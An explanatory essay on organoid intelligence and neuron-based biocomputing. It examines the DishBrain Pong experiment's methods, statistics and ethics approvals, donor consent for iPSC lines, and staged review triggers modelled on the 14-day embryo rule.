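# Organoid intelligence and neuron-based biocomputing as a test case for staged review

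## Living neurons on chips and the idea of review in stages

Neuron-based biocomputing uses living neurons, the signalling cells of the brain, to process information for a task. Researchers grow the neurons, mostly from human stem cells, on a chip that sends electrical pulses into them and picks up the pulses they give off. Software connects that activity to something outside the dish, such as a video game or a robot's touch sensor. The work comes out of ordinary laboratory neuroscience and has also been a small business for a few years. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, sells a machine called the CL1 that keeps neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. It costs about 35,000 US dollars, according to *Neural organoids* (2026), a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that advises on ethics in biology and medicine. A Swiss company, FinalSpark, rents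 out access to living neural tissue over the internet.

The business is growing in steps. In March 2026 Cortical Labs unveiled a small data centre of CL1 units in Melbourne and was building another in Singapore (Bloomberg, *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne*). By October it had linked 15 of the machines into one system (Thompson, 2026, *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*). The company advertises the technology on its website as "available to anyone".

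Machines containing human brain cells have gone on sale, and reviewers have looked at parts of the work behind them. But in Britain, for example, no law or regulator specifically covers the making or use of lab-grown neural tissue, because the Human Tissue Act 2004 excludes human material created outside the body in laboratories. Parliament wrote the Act after scandals over hospitals keeping dead patients' organs, and had no reason at the time to consider neurons on chips. It therefore takes some work to establish who reviewed these systems and what they examined.

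### From a skin cell to a neural culture or an organoid

A stem cell can copy itself and turn into more specialised cells. Biologists call it pluripotent if it can become almost any cell type in the body, including a neuron. Pluripotent cells used to come only from embryos, typically ones that couples had donated after fertility treatment. Takahashi and Yamanaka then showed, in mouse cells in 2006 and with colleagues in human cells in 2007, that adult cells could be reprogrammed into a similar state. These reprogrammed cells, often made from skin or blood, are called induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPSCs. The CL1's neurons come from stem cells that volunteers donated, according to the University of Melbourne's *Brett Kagan features in The Age on the future of human computing*.

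Two facts about iPSCs matter later for review. They involve no embryo, so embryo law does not apply to them. A laboratory can also store and multiply a cell line for years after the donation, and the cells still carry the donor's DNA.

With the right nutrients and growth factors, the stem cells turn into neurons. They can grow as a neural culture, which is a flat layer of neurons in a dish or on a chip, or as a neural organoid, which is a three-dimensional ball of neural tissue that models part of a developing brain. In an organoid, the stem cells largely organise themselves into layers and regions. An organoid is typically the size of a lentil and holds several million cells, and most organoids in use resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception. Organoids stop growing at about 4 millimetres because they have no blood vessels, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics'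 *Neural organoids in research* (2024). Food and oxygen have to soak in from outside, so the cells in the middle starve.

Researchers can get around that limit by fusing several organoids into an "assembloid", or by transplanting one into a rat's brain, where the rat's blood supply feeds it. Some of the best-known biocomputing work, including the DishBrain experiment of 2022, instead used flat cultures, which are simpler than organoids and look much less like a brain. People who argue publicly about "mini-brains" playing games tend to overlook this difference.

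### How a chip reads from neurons and writes to them

Neurons signal with brief electrical spikes. An electrode close to a neuron can detect these spikes, and can also trigger them with a small pulse of current. A multielectrode array is a chip with many small electrodes that detect and trigger spikes in the neurons growing on it. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) date the first arrays to the 1970s in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*.

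The routine use of closed loops is newer. In a closed loop, the neurons' activity changes the stimulation they receive next.

1. Software runs a simple simulated world, and turns the state of that world into a pattern of pulses at chosen electrodes.
2. The neurons fire, partly in reaction to the pulses and partly of their own accord.
3. The software reads the spikes and translates them into an action by a fixed rule, for instance "more firing on this side means move left".
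4. The action changes the simulated world, and the new state goes back to the neurons as new pulses.

The neurons receive only electrical pulses. That a given pulse stands for a ball or a wall is a convention in the software.

To train the cells, the experimenter also has to make good and bad performance lead to different stimulation. Patel and colleagues describe two theories that guide the choice of stimulation. Reinforcement learning treats some stimulation as a reward, which the system should learn to obtain more often. Active inference assumes that a brain acts to make its input less surprising. The surprise of an input is the negative logarithm of the probability that the brain's internal model assigns to it. On that view, experimenters can steer a culture with predictable feedback. Two of the authors work at Cortical Labs and so have an interest in the method, but they acknowledge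 that calibrating rewards and decoding the cells' internal states remain research problems.

### Responding, learning and feeling

Headlines about these systems often replace one of these words with the next. In 2021 *New Scientist* ran a headline about a lab-grown "human brain" whose eye-like structures "see" light. The organoids had light-sensitive tissue and reacted to light, which is much less than seeing.

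A system responds if its activity changes with its input, as a thermostat's does. The organoids responded in this sense in a 2025 Braille experiment by Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics summarises in its 2026 report. A robot scanned Braille letters, a computer converted each one into its own pattern of pulses, and the organoids' firing differed from letter to letter. Machine-learning models then identified the letters from the firing patterns, with an accuracy of about 61% using data from one organoid and 83% using combined data from more than one. On that description, the models did the learning, using signals from the organoids that were distinct enough to sort.

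Learning a task also requires that performance improve because of earlier experience. To show this, an experimenter needs comparison cultures that receive similar stimulation without the useful feedback, because firing patterns change anyway as neurons mature and as current passes through them.

Learning does not establish sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. (The DishBrain paper defined "sentience" in terms that did not require any feeling, which led to a dispute.) A "reward" in a dish is only a stimulus that the experimenter has assigned to good performance, and the label does not imply that the cells enjoy it. Nor does the absence of demonstrated learning rule out sentience, because tissue that nobody has connected to a task cannot show learning, whatever may be going on inside it. In 2025 Kim, Imaizumi and colleagues joined four organoids to model the route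 by which signals about pain and touch travel to the brain. That assembloid was not connected to a game, but it seems a more natural place to start worrying about pain than a flat culture that plays one.

Scientists broadly agree that current organoids lack the complexity needed for sentience, but they don't agree on what the signs of sentience would be if organoids developed it. In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues assessed octopuses, crabs and their relatives for sentience against eight criteria, some about the nervous system and some about behaviour, and their review influenced a change in British law. The behavioural criteria would be hard to apply to a neuron culture, because it has no body and its only behaviour is the output that software generates from its electrical spikes.

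Birch uses the idea of a sentience candidate to guide action under this uncertainty. A sentience candidate is a system with enough evidence of possible sentience to call for proportionate precautions, even without proof that it feels. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics adopts the term and wants a shared framework for identifying candidates among neural models. It suggests that a positive finding could prompt a mandatory ethical review in addition to the normal ones.

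### Review in stages, and the fourteen-day example

That suggestion is an example of staged review, in which research must pass a further, stricter review each time it reaches a defined point. The feature, method or aim that defines the point is called the trigger. Staged review is appealing because early, low-risk work can go ahead with little paperwork, while later work can't proceed on an approval given to simpler work. How well this works depends on which trigger is chosen.

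The best-known stopping point of this kind in biology is the limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody in the UK may create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. No licence can cover an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which marks the stage at which a single definite individual is thought to emerge. Because embryologists could disagree about when a streak has appeared, the Act treats it as present no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed, not counting time in storage. The work must then stop, and the laboratory destroys the embryo. The last stage here is a ban, but a gentler scheme would use the same trigger to send the project to a stricter committee.

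The 14-day limit came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the committee considered both the capacity to feel pain and the emergence of an individual, and was clear that an embryo does not suddenly acquire moral status on day 14. The committee needed a limit that people could check, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14".

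A 2025 commentary, *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, calls the rule a notable success for its clarity, its stability and the public trust it fostered. There is a good case for that, but the rule was easy to follow at first because nobody could keep an embryo alive in culture beyond five or six days. Two teams first reached day 14 in 2016, so for about 25 years the law prohibited something nobody could do. Pressure to change the limit followed once researchers could reach it. In 2024 the regulator recommended extending it to 28 days, as BioNews reports in *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. As of December 2026 the 14-day limit is still in force, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* is part of a review of it.

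Neurons on a chip have no obvious equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research, because an iPSC line has no fertilisation date to count from. Reviewers could count from the day the cells began turning into neurons, but two organoids of the same age can differ a lot in size and structure, and age doesn't indicate whether the tissue is connected to a computer.

### Where ordinary review can attach

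Even without a special review scheme, research passes several points where someone may ask questions about it. The British arrangements, which the 2026 Nuffield report maps in detail, are a fair guide to where those points are.

| Place | What sets review off | Who decides | Does it reach human neurons on a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | An experiment on a living vertebrate or cephalopod | A local animal welfare and ethics body, then the Home Office | Only if someone puts the tissue into an animal |
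| Human donors | Taking cells from a person for research | The donor, by consenting | At the start; consent usually covers research in general |
| Tissue | Storing human cells for research | The Human Tissue Authority; a stem cell bank's committee for embryonic lines | It covers the original sample, and stops once there is an iPSC line |
| Funder | A grant application | The public or charitable funder | Only if the project needs that money |
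| Institution | A project at a university or hospital | A local research ethics committee | Often, but with little guidance on what to ask |
| Product | A treatment for patients | The medicines regulator | Not if the product is a computer |

Suppose a company obtains an iPSC line from a donor who agreed years ago to unspecified research. It raises money from investors, uses no animals and sells a computer. The donor's consent might then be the only formal check, apart from any ethics advice the company chose to seek. A cell supplier could add another by writing a limit into its material transfer agreement, the contract that sets the terms on which one laboratory gives cells or other material to another.

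Universities are better placed because they have review committees, but those committees have had little guidance. The council announced only in October 2026, in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, that it would convene a group to write British best-practice guidance.

### Whole-brain emulation, and why neurons make a test case

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. An ordinary brain simulation, by contrast, captures features that many brains share. To build an emulation, researchers would have to map the brain's neurons and their connections, work out how each kind of cell and connection behaves, and run the result as software. Unlike an organoid, which is real brain tissue without the organisation of anyone's brain, an emulation would reproduce a brain's organisation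 without any tissue. Rules about animals or donors might apply to the brain that was scanned, but most rows of the table would not apply to the resulting file or the computer running it.

Neuron-based computing resembles emulation in the ways that matter for review. It is a new kind of system that might at some point be sentient, and existing rules were not written for it. Its makers develop it in steps, from a flat culture in a laboratory to a product and then to 15 linked machines, so no single step seems like the point to pause for review. Unlike emulation, it already has several years of papers, approvals, sales and public disputes to examine.

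The comparison is limited because most scientists think none of these systems feels anything, so the record shows only how review works when the stakes look low. Someone who thinks light review was proportionate can cite those low stakes, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics judges that legislation on neural organoids would be premature for now. Those who are less comfortable can answer that a harmless outcome doesn't justify the review process if nobody asked whether the systems could feel anything. In November 2025, a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers called for a continuing international process to monitor and guide the field. The documents can show whether anyone was responsible for asking that question at each step, even without a theory of consciousness.

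## The DishBrain experiment

DishBrain is a system in which neurons on a chip move the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. Cortical Labs built it with university colleagues in Melbourne and London. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that flat cultures of mouse and human neurons improved at the game within minutes. The paper uses "sentience" to mean roughly responsiveness to sensory impressions. Its separate claim about learning matters for review because "the tissue learns a task" is an obvious candidate for a trigger.

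### What rat neurons had already done

In 2001 Shahaf and Marom trained cultures of rat cortical neurons by sending pulses into one part of the network and stopping as soon as neurons in another part fired within a chosen 50-millisecond window. The end of the pulses served as the only reward. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* reports that after several rounds the neurons gave the required response quickly and reliably.

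Other laboratories found this hard to repeat. In *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (2010), le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten at the University of Twente made 16 attempts and got ten usable experiments. They stimulated each culture until a chosen electrode had picked up a response to at least two of the last ten pulses, or until ten minutes had passed, and then let it rest for five minutes. A culture that learns should need fewer pulses with each cycle. On average the cultures did, and the first ten cycles looked much like the original results, which covered only 10 to 12 cycles. After that, five of the ten cultures got worse for a while before settling at a low number of pulses. Three had reached a low number immediately, and two fluctuated with no clear trend.

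The Twente group also measured how much the connections in each network had changed, using an index where 0 means no change and 1 means every connection's strength changed by 100%. The index averaged 0.43 after training, 0.20 after random pulses and 0.10 after no pulses. The closed loop therefore changed the connections more than stimulation alone did, although the experimenters could not control which changes it made.

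By 2008 researchers were using richer tasks. In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) trained a simulated network to move a simulated animal into a target area and keep it there. They chose patterns of pulses according to the animal's behaviour, and random background pulses between these patterns helped the network keep what it had learned. In the same year they applied these principles to living neurons on a multielectrode array and trained them in goal-directed behaviour, according to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*.

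Monash University's press release for DishBrain, *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, nevertheless announced that a team had shown "for the first time" that brain cells in a dish can perform goal-directed tasks. The DishBrain paper makes a similar claim, although it cites the 2008 work on living neurons, which has "goal-directed learning task" in its title. The paper does not cite Shahaf and Marom. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) published a critical letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. In its reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023), the DishBrain team acknowledged that the paper's introduction had left out earlier work named by the critics, and gave lack of space as the reason.

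DishBrain was nevertheless new in several ways. It used human neurons as well as mouse neurons. The game ran continuously, with about 5 milliseconds between a spike and the next pulse. DishBrain used one fixed layout of output sites for every culture, whereas earlier experimenters chose the sites to suit each culture's activity. The team also chose the feedback to test a particular theory of how brains work.

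### One rally

The chip has about 26,000 electrodes on 8 square millimetres, and the software reads from 1,024 of them at a time. The team covered the chip with roughly 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or about a million cells grown from human iPSCs. Mouse cultures were ready to play after about ten days and most human ones after about eighty.

When the ball is at the far wall, the software sends 75-millivolt pulses, four times a second, to one of eight electrodes in a "sensory" area of the chip. The choice of electrode represents the ball's height relative to the paddle (place coding). The pulse rate represents the ball's distance (rate coding), rising steadily to 40 a second as the ball reaches the paddle's wall.

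Meanwhile, the software counts spikes in two "motor regions" elsewhere on the chip, and updates the game every 10 milliseconds. More activity in one region moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down. Few cultures are equally active in both regions, so the software rescales each region's activity towards a common target to keep the paddle from getting stuck at one end.

If the paddle meets the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, and the game continues. If it misses, randomly chosen electrodes deliver 150-millivolt pulses to the culture at random moments, about five a second, for four seconds. After another four seconds without stimulation, a new ball starts in a random direction.

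In a 20-minute session, the average culture played about 69 rallies, according to Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*. The consequences of each miss lasted eight seconds, so the average culture spent about nine minutes of the session on them.

### Why random pulses should teach anything

The team based its feedback on active inference, which rests on the free energy principle developed by Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. That principle holds that systems such as brains act to keep a quantity called variational free energy low. In the form that Patel and colleagues give, with *o* for the input a system receives and *s* for whatever in the world caused it,

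F = D[ q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ] − log p(o)

Here q(s) is the system's current guess about the causes, and p(s|o) is the best guess that its internal model allows, given the input. The first term measures the gap between the two guesses and is never negative. The second term is surprise, as active inference defines it. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise.

A system can lower F by improving its guesses or by acting so that it receives inputs it expects. Better guesses don't help with random pulses, because the pulses are unpredictable. The culture can lower F only by avoiding them, which in DishBrain means getting the paddle to the ball. If the theory is right, the culture's activity should drift towards patterns that produce hits, without food, dopamine or any other reward.

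Other explanations predict the same thing. Kagan and colleagues themselves mention that regular, rapid pulses may strengthen whatever connections were active during a hit, while random pulses may disrupt those active during a miss. The network may also learn whatever makes stimulation stop, as the title of *Learning by stimulation avoidance* suggests. In DishBrain, stimulation after a miss has twice the voltage and lasts forty times as long as stimulation after a hit, so an avoidance rule would also favour hitting.

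To test their explanation, the team used the information entropy of the neurons' firing, a measure of its variability, as a stand-in for surprise. As predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. But in a later experiment, it rose even more when a miss was followed by four seconds of silence. The team calls these results supportive but not conclusive, which seems right. The team used the theory to choose a form of feedback that appears to work, but that doesn't establish that it works for the reason the theory gives.

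### The main experiment

The main experiment compared five groups over 399 sessions.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | A culture receiving the full game | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Human neurons | A culture receiving the full game | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Rest | Living cultures receiving no pulses | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Medium only | Electrical noise from a chip without cells | 80 | 6 chips |
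| Simulation | Random numbers | 38 | 3 random seeds |

The main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss, compared between the first 5 minutes and the last 15. It rose significantly in the mouse and human groups but in none of the others. By the end, both groups of neurons had longer rallies than every control group. They also missed the opening ball less often than at the start. On rallies of more than three hits, the mouse neurons beat all the controls in the last 15 minutes, but the human neurons beat only the simulation, according to the paper's main text.

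The human cultures started out worse than the mouse cultures, the empty chips and the simulation. Part of their improvement may therefore be recovery from a bad start, perhaps caused by some disturbance when the pulses begin. But recovery alone would only have brought them level with the controls, and the human cultures ended above that level. They also ended slightly above the mouse cultures, which the researchers offer as preliminary support for the idea that human neurons process information better. That comparison is weak because the human and mouse cultures also differed in age, cell composition and how the team grew them.

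Each control rules out a particular mistake. Any apparent skill on an empty chip must come from electrodes picking up the software's own pulses. During a pilot study, the team discovered that its method for ignoring those pulses was failing, and replaced it. Kidney-derived cells, which do not fire, showed no learning either. The simulation moved the paddle more than any other group but did not play better, so more movement alone can't explain the gains.

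The rest sessions show how well a culture plays through spontaneous firing alone. They can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of stimulation itself, because a culture receives no pulses during rest.

### Does the feedback do the teaching?

For that the team ran a second experiment, with 486 sessions of mouse and human cultures over three days. It had three conditions.

- In the Stimulus condition, hits and misses had the consequences described above.
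- In the Silent condition, a miss brought silence for the same length of time, and then a new ball in a random direction. A hit brought no special pulse.
- In the No-feedback condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and carried on. The culture still received the ball's position, but no signal marked a hit or a miss.

The team scored each culture against its own play at rest. Only the Stimulus cultures improved significantly during a session. In the last 15 minutes, they did better than the Silent cultures, and the Silent cultures did better than the No-feedback cultures by a smaller margin.

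This is the best evidence in the paper that the consequences of play mattered, because all three groups received information about the ball. The Silent result also counts against the simplest avoidance explanation. If cultures learn whatever makes stimulation stop, the Silent cultures should have learned to miss, since a miss was followed by silence. Kagan and colleagues suggest that cultures can still learn a little from silence because the next ball is unpredictable. But the Silent cultures showed no significant improvement over time, so I would not treat them as strong evidence for either account.

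The conditions also differ in more than feedback. Only the Stimulus cultures received four-second bursts of strong pulses, and strong pulses may change a network whether or not they are random. A better test would give some cultures equally strong pulses in a fixed, predictable pattern after a miss, and give others a replay of another culture's feedback, unrelated to their own play. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation statistics differed between conditions, and list stimulation decoupled from the game as future work.

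### Sessions, cultures and hits

The team treated each session as a separate observation. For the human neurons, the paper reports a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is what a paired t-test gives for 138 independent sessions. But those sessions came from only 11 cultures, with 12 or 13 sessions each, and sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble each other. The paper found that cultures with lopsided activity could not outperform the controls, and a lopsided culture may well be lopsided in every session.

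If sessions from the same culture are positively correlated, the data are equivalent to fewer independent observations than there are sessions. A standard estimate of that smaller number is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of sessions, *m* is the number of sessions per culture and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same culture. If ρ were 0.3, the 138 human sessions would be equivalent to about 31 independent observations. If all sessions from a culture were identical, the 138 sessions would be equivalent to 11.

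The result holds even in that worst case. The human group's test statistic of 10.44 implies that the average gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of gains across sessions. The same relative gain in 11 independent cultures would give a p-value of about 0.015. The improvement in human neurons is therefore probably real, but far less certain than the published figure suggests. The comparisons with the control groups have the same weakness. Kagan and colleagues published their raw data and code, so anyone can redo the analysis using the culture as the unit of analysis.

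The team also set no sample size in advance, and neither randomised the experiments nor blinded the experimenters. It reasoned that experimenter bias could not influence such a controlled setup. Software ran the game, but people grew the cultures and decided which to test and when. The team did hide the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

The paper's main text gives test statistics and p-values for the neurons' improvement at Pong, but average rally lengths appear only in the graphs and supplement. The paper defines a "long" rally as one with more than three hits, which indicates the scale of play. The cultures beat chance but did not become good at the game. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, called the work "super cool" and described what the neurons did as simple circuit responses.

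Kagan and colleagues also found no robust learning from one session to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again each time. They say this is to be expected, because cortical neurons do not specialise in long-term memory. The experiment therefore supports adaptation over minutes in response to consequences, but not the claim that a culture learned Pong and could still play it the next day.

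An experiment without cells shows why the distinction matters. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-filled polymer gel to a similar game of Pong. Electric fields pull ions through the gel quickly, but the ions spread out again much more slowly, so earlier pulses affect how the gel conducts later ones. The software moved the paddle according to the ion concentration, and the gel's play also improved over time. Strong told ScienceAlert that the team had shown memory in the gel but not yet learning.

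The DishBrain result rests on comparisons between kinds of feedback as well as on improvement, so the gel does not refute it. But a review rule triggered by "improves at a task through electrical feedback" could also cover a polymer gel, and a rule that required memory from one day to the next might not have covered DishBrain.

### Later studies on the same platform

The group has since studied activity inside the cultures during play. In *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023) linked play to a near-critical state, in which activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads through the whole network. Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the first and last two minutes of each session. During play, but not at rest, the connections between 30 representative recording sites grew stronger on average and the network became less divided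 into separate clusters. As in the main experiment, the resting cultures received no pulses, so stimulation alone might account for some of the change.

Khajehnejad and colleagues also compared the neurons with three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each algorithm got 70 rallies, to match the 69 or so in a culture's session, and the team trained 150 copies of each from different random starting points. The neurons made more hits per rally than all three. When the algorithms trained for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the neurons.

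The researchers conclude that the neurons learn from fewer examples than the algorithms. The neurons did perform better over 70 rallies, but the algorithms had barely begun to learn by then, so the comparison is a weak test. The neurons and algorithms also received different information. In one version, the algorithms received the game as an image of 40 by 40 pixels, which is a lot to learn to interpret in 70 rallies. The team tried two simpler versions to make the comparison fairer. According to the paper, one gave the algorithms only the change in the ball's and paddle's positions since the previous moment, and the other gave them the ball's position but not the paddle's. DishBrain's electrodes, by contrast, signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle, which is the most useful information in Pong.

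None of this is a replication. Khajehnejad and colleagues used existing DishBrain recordings from 24 cultures and 437 sessions. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior*, a 2026 paper on what separates successful from unsuccessful learning, used a dataset with the same numbers of cultures and sessions. Reanalyzing old recordings can reveal more about those cultures, but it can't establish whether another laboratory's cultures would behave the same way.

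Outside evidence is harder to get because few groups have the equipment and skills. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, a 2025 review by Cortical Labs staff (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues), describes demonstrations of closed-loop learning as limited and cites only the DishBrain paper for rigorous systems that work in real time. A proper replication would need another team to grow its own neurons, run the game and count cultures as well as sessions. Le Feber and colleagues did the equivalent for the rat experiments. They reproduced the average effect, but their longer runs also revealed setbacks in half of the usable cultures, which the original 10 to 12 cycles had been too short to show.

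## Who approved DishBrain, and the dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues describe the approvals for DishBrain in a four-sentence ethics statement in the paper's methods section. The only committee they name oversees animal research. The team obtained the human cells under contracts with a supplier. The public dispute over whether the cultures were "sentient" began after the experiments.

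### The ethics statement, line by line

In the first sentence, the team states that it followed two Australian codes. The National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research (2007) applies to research on people and their tissue, and requires closer review for riskier work. A full human research ethics committee, which includes lay members, must approve anything above low risk. Institutions can use a quicker process for low-risk work and exempt some negligible-risk research that uses only existing, non-identifiable data. So a team could comply with the National Statement after a full committee hearing or a brief check by a research office.

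The Australian Code for the Care and Use of Animals for Scientific Purposes (2013) requires an animal ethics committee to approve a project before it starts. Researchers must show that they need the animals and will limit the number used and their suffering. As a guide, under the code, researchers should consider possible pain in embryos past the halfway point of gestation. The mouse embryos used for DishBrain were 15.5 days into a gestation of about 20 days.

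The Alfred Research Alliance Animal Ethics Committee B approved the mouse work under number E/1876/2019/M, apparently in 2019, about two years before the team released its first results. The team needed approval because it bred mice, moved pregnant females between sites and killed them to take neurons from the embryos' brains. Nothing in the DishBrain paper indicates that the committee also considered what would happen to the neurons afterwards, and the committee had little reason to do so because its purpose was to protect animals.

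According to the third sentence, the experiments were done at Monash University and the Alfred Hospital with "the appropriate personal and project licences and approvals". Personal and project licences are British terms for Home Office permits for animal experiments, so this looks like standard wording from somewhere else. The sentence doesn't identify any further approval.

According to the fourth sentence, the team used the human iPSCs "in keeping with" a material transfer agreement. The team doesn't report whether the agreement restricted use of the cells.

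The paper names no committee that reviewed the human-cell experiments. A committee may have approved them without being mentioned, or a research office may have decided that work with established cell lines didn't need committee review. Still, the team gave an approval number for the mouse work, and would probably have given one for the human work if it had one. Readers can't tell from the paper who, if anyone, reviewed the human-cell experiments or what they asked, and the journal published it without this information.

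Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, call the ethics statement "surprisingly short" and meagre on the ethical issues. That is a little unfair, because ethics statements are normally for recording approvals, not debating them. They are also too generous in saying that the statement notes successful applications to the team's institutions, since the only application it identifies is the one for mice.

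The mouse and human neurons played the same game under the same rules. Their paperwork differs because the mouse cells came from animals and the human cells came from frozen stock, and none of the paperwork described in the paper specifically covers the training. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that more neural organoid work now takes place in companies, which may have no established ethics review.

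### What the donors could have agreed to

Both human cell lines came from the foreskin of a newborn boy, and both reached Cortical Labs through the Murdoch Children's Research Institute in Melbourne. The first was made from skin cells in the catalogue of ATCC, an American cell repository. Researchers at the institute had edited the second, RM3.5, to glow green.

Some of the later cultures contained a third kind of human cell. For every 100,000 neurons, the team added 25,000 "primary human astrocytes", support cells that it bought from an American company. Primary cells are taken directly from tissue rather than grown from stem cells, so these came from a person's brain. The ethics statement doesn't mention these astrocytes.

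Any consent to use the newborns' foreskins must have come from their parents, but the paper gives no details of it. The parents could have agreed to research on tissue that the hospital would otherwise throw away, to the creation of a cell line, and perhaps to its sale. They could hardly have agreed to a neuron-based computer in particular, so their consent could cover DishBrain only through a general clause about future research. Such clauses are normal, and the National Statement recognises "unspecified" consent to any future research.

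The donors' age fits poorly with the company's later description of the technology. In *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) write that iPSC lines come from "consenting donations of adult tissue". Biologists often call any specialised cell from after birth "adult", so the phrase may be right in that sense. But the two people whose DNA was in DishBrain's neurons had no say, and may never have one if nobody kept a record linking them to the cells.

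In 2011 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics accepted general consent for future research, provided that donors are told about the range of possible uses and can set limits. In its 2026 report the council admits that the first condition is hard to meet for neural tissue, and gives biocomputing as an example of a use that few people could have foreseen even a few years earlier. The two main alternatives are tiered consent, in which a donor picks from a list of permitted uses at the start, and dynamic consent, in which the biobank stays in touch and the donor can update those choices as new uses appear. Both require money and staff time, and some donors would prefer not to be contacted again.

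Donors' wishes are hard to determine. In a British public dialogue in 2017, some participants thought tighter forms of consent might discourage them from taking part. In a later exercise across several European countries, most participants wanted some restrictions on broad consent, and information about who would own the tissue and who would profit. In an American interview study, some people saw a neural organoid as an extension of the donor. Someone with that view might care a great deal whether the organoid is used in a drug test or in a machine for sale. As the council describes them, however, none of these studies covered computing.

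The council recommends that research institutions and biobanks review their consent policies, and that consent forms mention neural organoids and similar models where such uses "can realistically be envisaged". This is sensible but leaves gaps. The council's list of uses that donors may find especially important includes commercial use, genetic analysis and research in animals, but not computing. The council also describes self-organisation as the key feature of organoids and similar models, so a biobank could mention organoids in its form without covering flat cultures like DishBrain's. New forms also do nothing about existing cell lines, which a company in a hurry will turn to first.

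In their 2023 paper, Kagan and colleagues call informed consent "particularly challenging" for these systems and say that donors should understand the specific implications and have time to reflect. But they then set donor issues aside, arguing that these should not hold up early research because giving skin, saliva or a little blood is nearly harmless and a few donors can supply a large number of systems. The first reason addresses physical risk, but the worry is about how the cells are used. The second is also a reason for concern, since one inadequate consent would then affect a large number of systems. Kagan and colleagues also want cell lines from people of more varied ancestry for drug testing, which means more donors.

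### "Responsive to sensory impressions"

Cortical Labs drew much more criticism for using the word "sentience" than for its approvals. The paper's title says that neurons "exhibit sentience". In the introduction, the team proposes that the cultures meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The definition comes from a 2020 paper by Friston and two co-authors. It requires a system to learn how it and the world affect each other and to work out from its inputs when to act, but doesn't require it to feel anything.

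Most people use the word "sentience" differently. The British Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, for example, concerns the capacity to feel. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, told reporters that the team "could find no better term" for a device that takes in information, processes it and responds in real time. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre replied that many AI systems fit the same description. A New England Skeptical Society (2022) blog post, published two days after the paper, doubted that the cells were playing Pong and called the paper's title "far more misleading" than that idea.

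The formal objection appeared in March 2023, in the journal that had published the paper. Two neuroscientists, Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk, wrote the letter, and Balci and colleagues commented on drafts and signed it, making 30 names in all. They reported a widespread negative reaction among scientists and called it legitimate. They objected mainly to the claim that a single layer of neurons can display "intelligent and sentient behavior". They also accused the team of overselling its work, and worried that misunderstandings would drive the ethical debate.

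In a reply published alongside the letter, Kagan and colleagues on the DishBrain team say they meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense, in keeping with the free energy principle, which gives several everyday words a technical meaning. Under that principle, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and "sentience" can likewise mean responsiveness. The team adds that researchers have counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, that it briefed science reporters carefully, and that less than 9% of the response to its work was negative.

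These points do not fully answer the objection. The 71 definitions are of intelligence, but the complaint was mostly about sentience. The 9% figure measures whether people liked the work, and someone could like it because they believed the cells had feelings. The word "sentience" was also in the title of the December 2021 preprint, before the technical meaning was clearly defined. According to the reply, the clear definition in the published version resulted from comments on that preprint.

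There is some direct evidence that readers misunderstood. New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, a friendly interview with Kagan, defines sentience as the ability to experience sensations or feelings, then describes the neurons as having an "apparent preference" for orderly pulses. The interviewer also remarks that the company had "leaned in" to the sentience idea in some of its advertising. A technical definition in the paper's introduction can't do much to correct the impression left by such coverage and advertising.

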